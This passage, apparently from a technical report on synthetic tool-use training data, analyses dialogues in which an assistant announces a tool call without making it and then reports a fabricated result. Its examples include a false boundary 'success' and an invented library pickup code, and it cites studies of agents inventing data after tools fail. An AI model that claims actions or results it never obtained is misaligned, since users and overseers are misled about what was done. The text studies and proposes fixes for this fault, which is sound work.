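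A reliable estimate requires people to label a random sample of the flagged dialogues and another of the unflagged ones, with every call and tool reply in view. Suppose they check 200 of the 800 flagged dialogues and find that 150 are bad, which is 75%, or about 600 of the 800. They also check 400 of the 9,200 unflagged dialogues and find that eight are bad, which is 2%, or about 184 of the 9,200. The data set therefore has roughly 784 bad dialogues, and the detector's recall is about 600/784, or 77%.

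After filtering, the best estimate is that 184 bad dialogues remain. The 95% interval for eight bad dialogues in 400 runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the true number could be from about 90 to 360. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged dialogues, so labelling more of them would help most. Even if the reviewers had found no bad dialogues among the 400, the upper limit would still be just under 1%, or nearly 90 dialogues.

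## What a model learns from fabricated replies

What a model learns from a few hundred bad dialogues among 10,000 determines whether they matter. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but the training objective gives a fairly clear prediction, and several experiments are relevant to parts of it.

### Which tokens count

During supervised fine-tuning, the developer chooses which of the model's token predictions count. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, express this choice in a single loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

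L = − (Σ_A log p + λ Σ_O log p) / (|A| + λ|O|)

p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A is the set of tokens in the assistant's messages, and O is the set in the tool's messages. Setting λ to 0 is called loss masking. The tool's messages stay in the model's context, but the model is not trained to produce them. Setting λ to 1 gives them the same weight as the assistant's messages. The loss excludes the user's messages in both cases.

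Developers usually mask tool replies in the training loss. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does this for 30,395 demonstrations, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that masking keeps the model from learning to predict those replies.

For the main parts of the field-boundary dialogue, the two settings work out like this:

| Part of the dialogue | With masking | Without masking |
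|---|---|---|
| The user's request and coordinates | Read only | Read only |
| The sentence announcing the boundary, and the marker that ends the assistant's turn | Learned | Learned |
| The tool message with `boundary-67890` | Read only | Learned |
| The report that the boundary is defined | Learned | Learned |
| The call for the weather forecast | Learned | Learned |
| The simulated forecast | Read only | Learned |
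| The assistant's summary of the forecast | Learned | Learned |

The effects described in the next two subsections are predictions from this objective, not experimental results.

### The missing call

The sentence "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." does no harm by itself, since an assistant may announce a call and then make it. The problem is that the next token ends the message instead of starting the call.

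Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to starting a call at this point and 0.2 to ending its turn. The dialogue ends the turn here, so the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A model computes probabilities from a score for each possible token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token. The derivative is therefore 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for ending the turn and 0.7 for starting a call. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so ending becomes more likely and calling less likely. A model that was already going to end its turn would hardly change, so the dialogue has the strongest effect on a model that would have handled the request correctly.

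The success report is harder to judge. With masking, the fabricated message affects training only through the assistant tokens after it, as *ACC* (2026) notes for tool responses in general. Reporting what a tool message contains is a good habit, but most of this report is predictable without the message. The user asked for a boundary and gave the field's identifier, so a model could guess that the assistant will say the boundary for `field-12345` "has been successfully defined". Only the remark in brackets, "status: defined", clearly copies the tool's wording. The example therefore does little to teach the model to check for a result before claiming success.

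In use, no tool agent steps in when the model announces a call without making it. The harness finds no call, treats the message as finished and waits for the user, who sees a promise but no result. If the user asks whether the boundary is ready, the model may then make the call. It may instead report success without making the call, because in its training data it did so after a tool message that matched no call.

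How often this would happen depends on where the faults are. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 2% of the turns that need a tool contain an announcement instead of a call, and nothing in the requests distinguishes those turns, a perfectly fitted model would skip the call 2% of the time. Lowering the *temperature*, a sampling setting, makes likely tokens likelier and so reduces this rate. At 0.6, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their tests, it would be about 0.15%.

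Faults do more harm when they cluster. If the assistant agent skipped the call in nearly every boundary request but in no others, the model would learn to skip it for those requests. A low defect rate across the whole data set would hide this, so it's worth counting the faults for each tool separately.

### Learning to write the result

Without masking, the model also learns to produce the tool's message from the request and the announcement. The message is quite predictable. The field names probably come from the tool's description, and the digits in `boundary-67890` continue those in `field-12345`.

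Users might rarely see a model write a message in the tool's role, because most serving software stops the model at the end of its own turn. In a text format such as the one in the Hugging Face lesson, however, a model without a stop sequence could write the whole exchange itself. A model might also put an invented result in its own message, because the same weights produce both kinds of message.

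An asserted result trains the model to invent things even if the developer masks tool messages, because the result is part of the assistant's own text. In the library example, the assistant makes up the pickup code 4471. Nothing earlier in the dialogue determines this number, so the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 10,000 four-digit codes, which leaves a loss of ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The model can still learn to state a code at that point in the dialogue. If a tool reply had supplied the number, the model could have brought the loss close to zero by copying it, and would have learned to copy.

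In use, this habit is the most harmful to the user, who would arrive at the library with a code that doesn't work. The harness doesn't intervene because it processes the reply as an ordinary message.

### Experiments with masked and unmasked tool output

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, warns that training on tool output teaches a model to hallucinate it. Zhang and colleagues compare the two settings most directly, but they measure task success rather than hallucination.

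They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 records of an agent working at a computer's command line. The tool output in these records is the text the terminal printed, which makes up about 45% of all tokens. They trained one version of each model to predict only the agent's messages and another to predict the terminal output as well. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each figure has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points.

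| Model and stage | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Neither the masked nor the unmasked models did consistently better. But with 16 attempts per task after reinforcement learning, the larger unmasked model solved 27.0% of the tasks and the larger masked model solved 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues think learning the terminal's output preserves the model's understanding of what each command does. After fine-tuning, the masked models were worse at predicting terminal output than before.

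In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) instead added terminal output to the loss during reinforcement learning. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on the same benchmark from 2.70% to 5.17% and Qwen3-14B's from 5.17% to 10.79%. They gave the terminal output a weight of 0.05. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the model issued commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. The gain isn't reliable. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to their masked 8B model, it scored 9.6%, below the 12.3% it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning.

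These experiments show that a model can learn to predict tool output without becoming a generally worse agent. They don't show whether it invents more results, because neither team counted invented ones. The terminal output was also genuine and followed a command the agent had issued, so the models could learn what a command leads to. From the fabricated part of the field-boundary dialogue, they would learn that a promise leads to a result, so the benefits of unmasking probably don't carry over to such data.

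### ToolWeave's benchmark scores

Khandelwal and colleagues provide the only scores here for models trained on data with documented fabrication. They fine-tuned three open models on about 3,200 dialogues from each of three pipelines and tested them on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark:

| Model | No fine-tuning | ToolDial | ToolFlow, rebuilt | ToolWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.25% | 1.75% | 7.50% | 21.12% |
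| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.50% | 3.75% | 23.50% | 39.75% |
| Phi-4 | 3.12% | 2.00% | 10.12% | 29.50% |

The benchmark runs the model's calls and gives credit for a dialogue only if every step is right. It would therefore penalise a model that announces calls without making them, but the final score doesn't distinguish this mistake from the many others it penalises.

ToolFlow's data beat ToolDial's with all three models, even though it had about three times as many dialogues with invented text in the count of 200 from each. This suggests that invented text was not the main influence on these scores. ToolFlow's data improved two of the models. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 1.75 points, which is 14 of the benchmark's 800 dialogues and could easily be chance.

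ToolDial has other faults that could explain its low scores. Its dialogues follow fixed patterns with at most two calls each, and Khandelwal and colleagues found invented tool names in 30.5% of them, compared with 5.0% of ToolFlow's.

ToolWeave's lead also has several possible explanations. One is that its data contains more requests that the assistant needs several calls to answer. These make up 44.87% of user requests in ToolWeave's data, compared with 6.77% in ToolFlow's and 4.47% in ToolDial's. Of the 800 benchmark dialogues, 648 include at least one such request.

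The mistakes that Khandelwal and colleagues deliberately add to finished dialogues help too. Together with rephrased requests and disguised tool names, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 13.62% to 19.88% when the open model GPT-OSS-120B generated the data. In one type of added mistake, a necessary tool is missing, so the assistant declines until the user supplies the tool's description. Scores in the benchmark's missing-tool category rose from 14.5% to 21.5%. This suggests that examples of declining reduce invention, but again the data changed in several ways at once.

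The planner comparison comes closer to isolating the cause. Khandelwal and colleagues replaced ToolWeave's detailed planner with a ToolFlow-style one, with GPT-OSS-120B as the generator and none of these additions. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 13.62% to 7.50%, or from 109 correct dialogues to 60. The drop looks twice as large in the paper's main list of ablations because the 7.50% is compared there with the 19.88% for the full pipeline, which includes the additions.

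A drop of 49 dialogues is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions. It also accounts for the entire gap between the two pipelines, since the complete ToolFlow copy scored 7.62% with the same generator. The plan therefore matters, but the score doesn't separate the benefit of avoiding fabricated replies from that of making more linked calls or inventing fewer arguments.

Khandelwal and colleagues also don't state whether they masked tool messages, so readers can't tell from their scores whether the models learned only from the assistant's side of each exchange.

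### Invented results with other causes

A model can invent tool results before a developer adds any tool-use dialogues to its training, so those dialogues don't explain every invented result. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the user tells Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released, to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, but the model has no tools. It promises to use the tool and then, in the same message, reports that "after using the tool" it found the address 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. Data could still be the cause, because the model's original training data may have included dialogues like ToolFlow's.

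Reasoning training can make a model hallucinate much more often when it lacks the tool it needs. Yin and colleagues gave a model 296 requests that it could answer only with a tool it didn't have, and a judge marked 34.8% of the responses as hallucinated. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before calling tools, and the rate rose to 90.2%. In that training, a program executed the calls and returned the results, so the increase didn't come from imitating fabricated replies. Training on school mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate.

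These percentages overstate the rate of invented results, because the judge also counted attempts to call a tool that didn't exist. It is also uncertain whether reasoning is responsible for the increase. When Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without the reasoning step, the rate rose only to 41.4%. But that version also learned less, with an average reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45, so some of the difference may come from how thoroughly each model learned to rely on tools.

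In another part of their study, they trained the reasoning model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response said so and the rejected one invented the tool and its output. The hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but the model's average reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Examples can evidently teach a model to invent less, and probably also to invent more, though this experiment didn't test the latter.

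**Failing tools** are another cause. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, where every tool reply is unusable, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer in 14.10% of 688 cases, nearly always by stating a value that the reply didn't support. The rate was zero when the reply reported an error and 45.3% when the reply was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern in four other models working with real files and databases. Of 2,100 runs with a deliberate fault, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong or unsupported answer, rising to 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The actual total was $48,750. To check that the content of the reply was responsible, the researchers changed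 only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Partial data led to invention in 35.2% of runs and explicit refusal in 16.0%.

Most of these answers are misreported replies, since the agent did make a call. But the pattern is relevant to a model that announces a call and doesn't make it. These studies found that models invent most when they get no sign that a tool has failed, and the harness usually returns nothing when no call is made. A harness that detected the announcement and returned a message that no call had run might prevent the false report that follows.

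The two lines of research seem to conflict on the effect of reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yin and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised hallucination from 5.1% to 8.8%, though this is a difference of only 11 responses. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model notice something odd in a reply it already has, but makes it more likely to try to answer when it has no tool. Neither study tested both situations, so this is a guess.

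The instructions also make a large difference. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded cut the rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. A plain instruction to use only the tools provided barely helped Yin and colleagues' reasoning model, which went from 90.2% to 87.5%. In the metal-printing test, a filter that looks for tool-call markup and typical model values blocked 82% of the answers given under the assistant's normal prompt, but only 12% and 11% under two neutral prompts. Most answers under a neutral prompt still gave figures, so the prompt seems to have changed the form of the invention more than the amount, as *AgentAM* partly acknowledges.

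Invention can be much rarer in a working product. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examines 1,275 messages in which a deployed flight-search assistant listed flights. In 1,245 of them, every row came from the data the assistant had received. Another 25 garbled real rows, for example by changing a flight number. Only five contained wholly invented flights, with placeholder numbers such as UA123. All five came from two conversations in which the model never received the table the user had asked about. Here too, the data was missing before the model invented anything. The developers have since fixed the fault.

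### An experiment that would isolate the fault

No published experiment seems to vary the share of fabricated replies in a tool-use data set while keeping everything else the same. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) shows how to set one up, although it doesn't involve tools. It starts with 11,265 clean examples, corrupts them in four ways, such as reversing the words, and trains models on data that is 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% corrupted.

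For fabricated replies, the clean data could be a few thousand dialogues from a pipeline with a gate. A program would then make two faulty versions of each dialogue. It would create an unmatched tool message by replacing one call with a sentence such as "Let me check that for you". It would create an asserted result by removing the call and its reply but keeping the assistant's report. The tasks, tools and remaining text would be the same in all versions, unlike in the comparison between ToolFlow and ToolWeave.

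Shares of 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% would cover both a filtered data set and a badly broken one. Training on every combination of share and fault, with and without masking, takes 16 runs, plus two on clean data. Using three random seeds for each brings the total to 54 runs. At 3,200 dialogues per run, a small model would be enough to start with.

Two more versions would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the dialogue would stop after the announcement, with no result. If this version does as much harm as the unmatched tool message, the missing call is the cause and the fabricated reply adds no further harm. In the second, all the faults would involve the same few tools, to test whether clustering matters as much as we would expect from the objective.

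The test should use a real harness with working tools and no tool agent to make up for the model's mistakes. For each request, a program would record whether the model made a call, announced one without making it, or claimed a result it didn't have. The test should also cover the model before fine-tuning, because starting rates differ widely between models. On Yin and colleagues' requests without tools, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 62.5% of responses and the much larger Kimi K2 in 1.0%.

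Small effects need a fairly large test. The number of requests per model required to detect a rise from p₁ to p₂, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 2% to 4%, this gives about 1,140 requests. A benchmark with 800 dialogues would often miss such a change, even if it counted invented results separately.

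## Dropping, repairing or masking affected dialogues

A flagged dialogue usually contains good messages too. In the field-boundary dialogue, two of the assistant's five messages, the announcement and the success report, belong to the fabricated exchange, and the other three deal with the weather. Dropping the dialogue loses a good clarifying question and a good tool call, but keeping it unchanged trains the model to end its turn where it should have called a tool.

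| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the dialogue | Few dialogues have faults, or most turns in this one do | Loses sound turns and can skew the data |
| Cut it before the faulty assistant message | The fault comes late in a long dialogue | Loses everything after the fault |
| Regenerate from that message | The pipeline and tool descriptions still exist | Costs new model requests |
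| Insert the missing call | Earlier messages supply every required argument | Later messages may no longer fit |
| Mask the faulty assistant messages | Sound turns follow and don't depend on the fault | The model still reads the fault |
| Make the faulty message the rejected half of a preference pair | The developer plans preference training and can supply the correct call | Needs another training stage |

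Dropping is the simplest choice because nobody has to work out what the assistant should have done. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only dialogues that pass a rule-based check and then a judge that looks for invented arguments. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 dialogues from this pipeline raised its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark from 18.00% to 30.25%. The paper doesn't compare dropping with repair, but the result shows that a pipeline can discard whole dialogues and still produce useful data.

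If a developer cuts the dialogue just before the fabricated tool message, the dialogue ends with the assistant's announcement, and the model still learns to stop after it. The cut has to remove the announcement too. In the field-boundary dialogue, that leaves only the user's request and nothing to train on. If the fault were in the eighth assistant message, the first seven could still be used for training.

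If the pipeline is still available, the best option is to regenerate the dialogue from the faulty message, with a gate in the scheduler. The agents then write every later message with the new reply in their context, so nobody has to fix inconsistencies by hand.

### Repairing the field-boundary dialogue

Inserting the call takes less work if the rest of the dialogue can stay. Khandelwal and colleagues don't print the boundary tool's description, so the tool and argument names below are invented, but the argument values come from the user's first message.

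```
define_field_boundary({
  "field_id": "field-12345",
  "boundary": <the user's GeoJSON, copied unchanged>
})
```

The repair has four steps:

1. List the tool's required arguments and find each value in a message before the announcement.
2. Replace "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." with the call.
3. Send the call to the tool agent and replace the old tool message with its new reply.
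4. Search the later messages for values from the old reply and update them.

Suppose the new reply is `{"field_boundary_id": "boundary-20418", "status": "created"}`. No later message contains `boundary-67890`, so changing the identifier requires no other edits. But the assistant's report repeats the old status in "successfully defined (status: defined)", so the part in brackets has to become "status: created".

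The third step is necessary even though the new reply will be invented too, because the tool agent wrote `boundary-67890` without a call, so nothing required it to consider the arguments. GeoJSON gives positions as longitude and latitude in degrees, and both run from 10 to 40 here, so the field would stretch from Niger to eastern Turkey and cover about six million square kilometres. A boundary tool with any sensible limit on area would return an error. If the tool agent returns one, the success report is false, and the pipeline has to regenerate the dialogue from that point.

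The same applies whenever a later message depends on what the old reply meant. In the library example, a new reply might report no copies of *Middlemarch* instead of two. Changing the number in the assistant's answer isn't enough if the user then asks to reserve a copy.

The misreported weather forecast needs its own correction. Afterwards, the structural and grounding checks should run again on the whole dialogue.

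### When the user never gave an argument

Suppose the boundary tool also required the farm's identifier, as the weather tool does. The call should appear in the second message, but the user doesn't give `farm-abc123` until the seventh. A language model that repairs the dialogue with the full text in view could easily copy the identifier into the second message. The value would be genuine, but the assistant couldn't have known it yet. A model trained on the repaired dialogue would learn to fill in arguments before it has their values.

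The assistant should instead ask the user for the farm's identifier and make the call once the user gives it. This makes the later question about the identifier redundant, so the developer should delete that question and the user's answer. The weather call can then directly follow the weather request.

If the missing value appears nowhere in the dialogue, the user agent can make one up when the assistant asks, because the user's facts are invented anyway. The assistant agent must not invent the value itself, because once deployed it would have to get it from a real person or a tool.

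Published tests of repair don't seem to cover fabricated tool replies. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has language models filter or repair about 40,000 function-calling examples with errors deliberately added to the arguments, function labels, tool schemas and the match between request and call. But each example consists of one request, the tool schemas and the target calls, without any tool replies.

### Masking the faulty turns

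Masking only the fabricated tool message does not help. Developers usually mask tool messages already, and the model would still learn to end its turn after the announcement.

The mask therefore has to cover both the whole announcement, including the end marker, and the success report that relies on the fabricated reply. It should also cover the misreported forecast if nobody corrects it. The model can then learn from the weather call and the request for the farm's identifier.

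*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit from this kind of masking in recordings of an agent using websites. A judge scored every action from 0 to 10. The researchers kept all the actions in the context but trained the model only on those that scored above 5. Training on these 46,000 steps gave an average score of 39.6 across ten websites, compared with 29.9 for training on all 97,000 steps from the same runs. However, more than half of the steps were bad, so masking would help much less in a data set with a few fabricated replies.

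Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, worked with data much closer to ToolFlow's, in which language models play the user, the assistant and the tool. They split each dialogue into one training example per assistant message. Each example contains everything up to that message, but the loss covers only the message itself. A judge decides which messages are good enough to use. For Qwen3-8B, trained on the synthetic dialogues with and without this filter, the results were mixed:

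| Benchmark | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 (Berkeley) | 44.11 | 46.87 |
| τ-bench | 35.31 | 42.31 |
| τ²-bench | 41.73 | 38.85 |

The filter's gain on τ-bench comes entirely from the airline tasks, since the retail scores are identical with and without the filter, and the score on τ²-bench fell. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the filter significantly improves performance.

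Their judge might also accept part of the fabricated exchange, because it checks whether the latest response fits the dialogue so far, and the success report fits the fabricated tool message. For this fault, the structural check is a better way to choose which messages to mask. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches for error messages to find and mask mistaken steps by coding agents, and this masking raised performance by more than two points. The same search would miss the fabricated reply because that reply reports success.

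Masked messages also remain in the context, so the model is still trained on later turns that follow an announcement and a result with no call between them. The effect is probably small, but inserting the missing call avoids it.

### Using the fault as a rejected example

A faulty message can be useful as an example of what not to do. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the developer gives the model a preferred response c and a rejected response r to the same conversation. The loss is

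L = −log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

π is the probability the model gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive constant. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

For the field-boundary dialogue, both responses could begin with "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." The preferred response would then make the call, and the rejected one would end there. The probability of the shared sentence cancels out of the formula, so training acts only on the choice between making the call and ending the turn. This works if the format allows text and a call in one message, as ToolFlow's flight-booking example does.

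In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million pairs in a similar way from TOUCAN's recordings. The preferred response is the recorded call, and the rejected one is a small language model's different response to the same history. Some rejected responses contain no call. Training Granite-4.1-3B on samples of this data raised its average score on the "live" part of the Berkeley benchmark from 76.54% to 77.55%, but lowered it on the "non-live" part from 87.04% to 86.81%.

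Their data contains no cases in which the assistant should not call a tool, and they found that the trained models tend to call one rather than abstain. Preference pairs made only from missing calls would have the same bias. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes both pairs that favour calling and pairs that favour holding back. In the first kind, the assistant calls a tool in the preferred dialogue and turns the request down in the rejected one. In the second, it asks for missing arguments in the preferred dialogue and calls the tool without them in the rejected one.

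When Jung and colleagues fine-tuned a model further on only the preferred dialogues, its score for making calls fell by 45%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected dialogues with a basic form of DPO avoided this drop. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model needs the contrast between the two to learn when to ask a question and when to call a tool. If so, a set of repaired dialogues with many new clarifying questions also needs enough examples of immediate calls.

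### How dropping changes the remaining data

A dialogue with more tool calls is more likely to contain a fabricated reply, so dropping flagged dialogues removes a larger share of the long ones. In the following invented example, a pipeline produces 10,000 dialogues of four lengths. Each turn that needs a tool has an independent 5% chance of containing a fabricated reply, and the developer finds and drops every affected dialogue. A dialogue with k turns that need a tool therefore survives with probability 0.95ᵏ.

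| Tool turns per dialogue | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,572 | 86% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1,470 | 74% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,382 | 84% |

Dropping affected dialogues lowers the average from 3.7 tool turns per dialogue to 3.2, and the share of dialogues with 12 tool turns from 10% to 6.4%. It removes all of the roughly 1,850 faulty tool turns in the original 37,000, but also about 8,300 sound ones. Cutting each dialogue before its first fault would lose only about 4,400 sound tool turns, though most of those would come from the later parts of long dialogues. Masking would keep nearly all the sound tool turns.

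Real filters can remove far more dialogues. *CM2* starts with 310,000 synthetic tool-use dialogues. Rules reduce these to 280,000, and a language model then reduces them to 30,000. *DART-Math* (2024) measures the bias towards easy examples in a mathematics data set whose creators generated solutions and kept only the correct ones. This filter removed more than half of the hardest questions, although these had been the largest group in the original set.

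Before and after filtering, a developer should count:

- dialogues at each length, in user turns and in tool calls;
- requests that need several calls, and calls that use an earlier call's result;
- calls to each tool;
- clarifying questions and refusals.

*ISE* (2026) reports that 91.1% of its 23,132 retained runs have six to ten user turns and 50% are rated complex. The same figures for the rejected runs would show how the filter changed the data. Counts for each tool also matter because faults can cluster around particular tools. If every boundary request lacked its tool call, dropping the affected dialogues would remove the boundary tool from the data.

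The average number of tool turns can hide the loss of long dialogues. *WebWatcher* (2025) discards runs with hallucinated content, then any run with fewer than three tool calls. In the invented example, the same minimum would raise the average to 5.0 tool turns, above the original 3.7, without restoring any of the 460 lost dialogues with 12 tool turns. Regenerating the lost dialogues from their original plans is a better remedy.

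### Errors worth keeping

Some faulty calls should stay in the data because they show how to recover. Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LAM SIMULATOR*, let agents attempt tasks with working tools. They keep a run only if its final answer matches the known one and the agent either made no errors or corrected each tool error in its next action. They include the corrected errors because a model in use will encounter errors too and needs examples of what to do next.

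Khandelwal and colleagues add such errors deliberately and also keep the original dialogue. In one type, the assistant calls a similar but wrong tool, gets an unhelpful response and then chooses the right one. In another, it attempts a sequence of three or more calls in reverse order. Each premature call lacks a value from an earlier step and gets an error message, after which the assistant carries out the sequence correctly.

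A developer can keep these recoveries without training the model to make the original mistakes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, mask the wrong step but train on the reflection and correction that follow. In their shopping example, the user wants a beige bath brush, but the agent selects green before noticing the mismatch and selecting beige.

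The field-boundary dialogue has no such recovery. The tool message reports success, and the assistant accepts it and continues. Hoang and colleagues' condition on errors would not exclude this dialogue, because it contains no tool error to correct. The problem doesn't arise in their system, because a program checks and runs each call.

A developer could turn the fault into an example of recovery by replacing the fabricated reply with a message that no tool call was found, followed by the correct call. The assistant's announcement of the call it didn't make would need masking. This is worth doing only if the harness that will run the trained model sends such a message, since otherwise the model would learn to wait for a message it won't receive.
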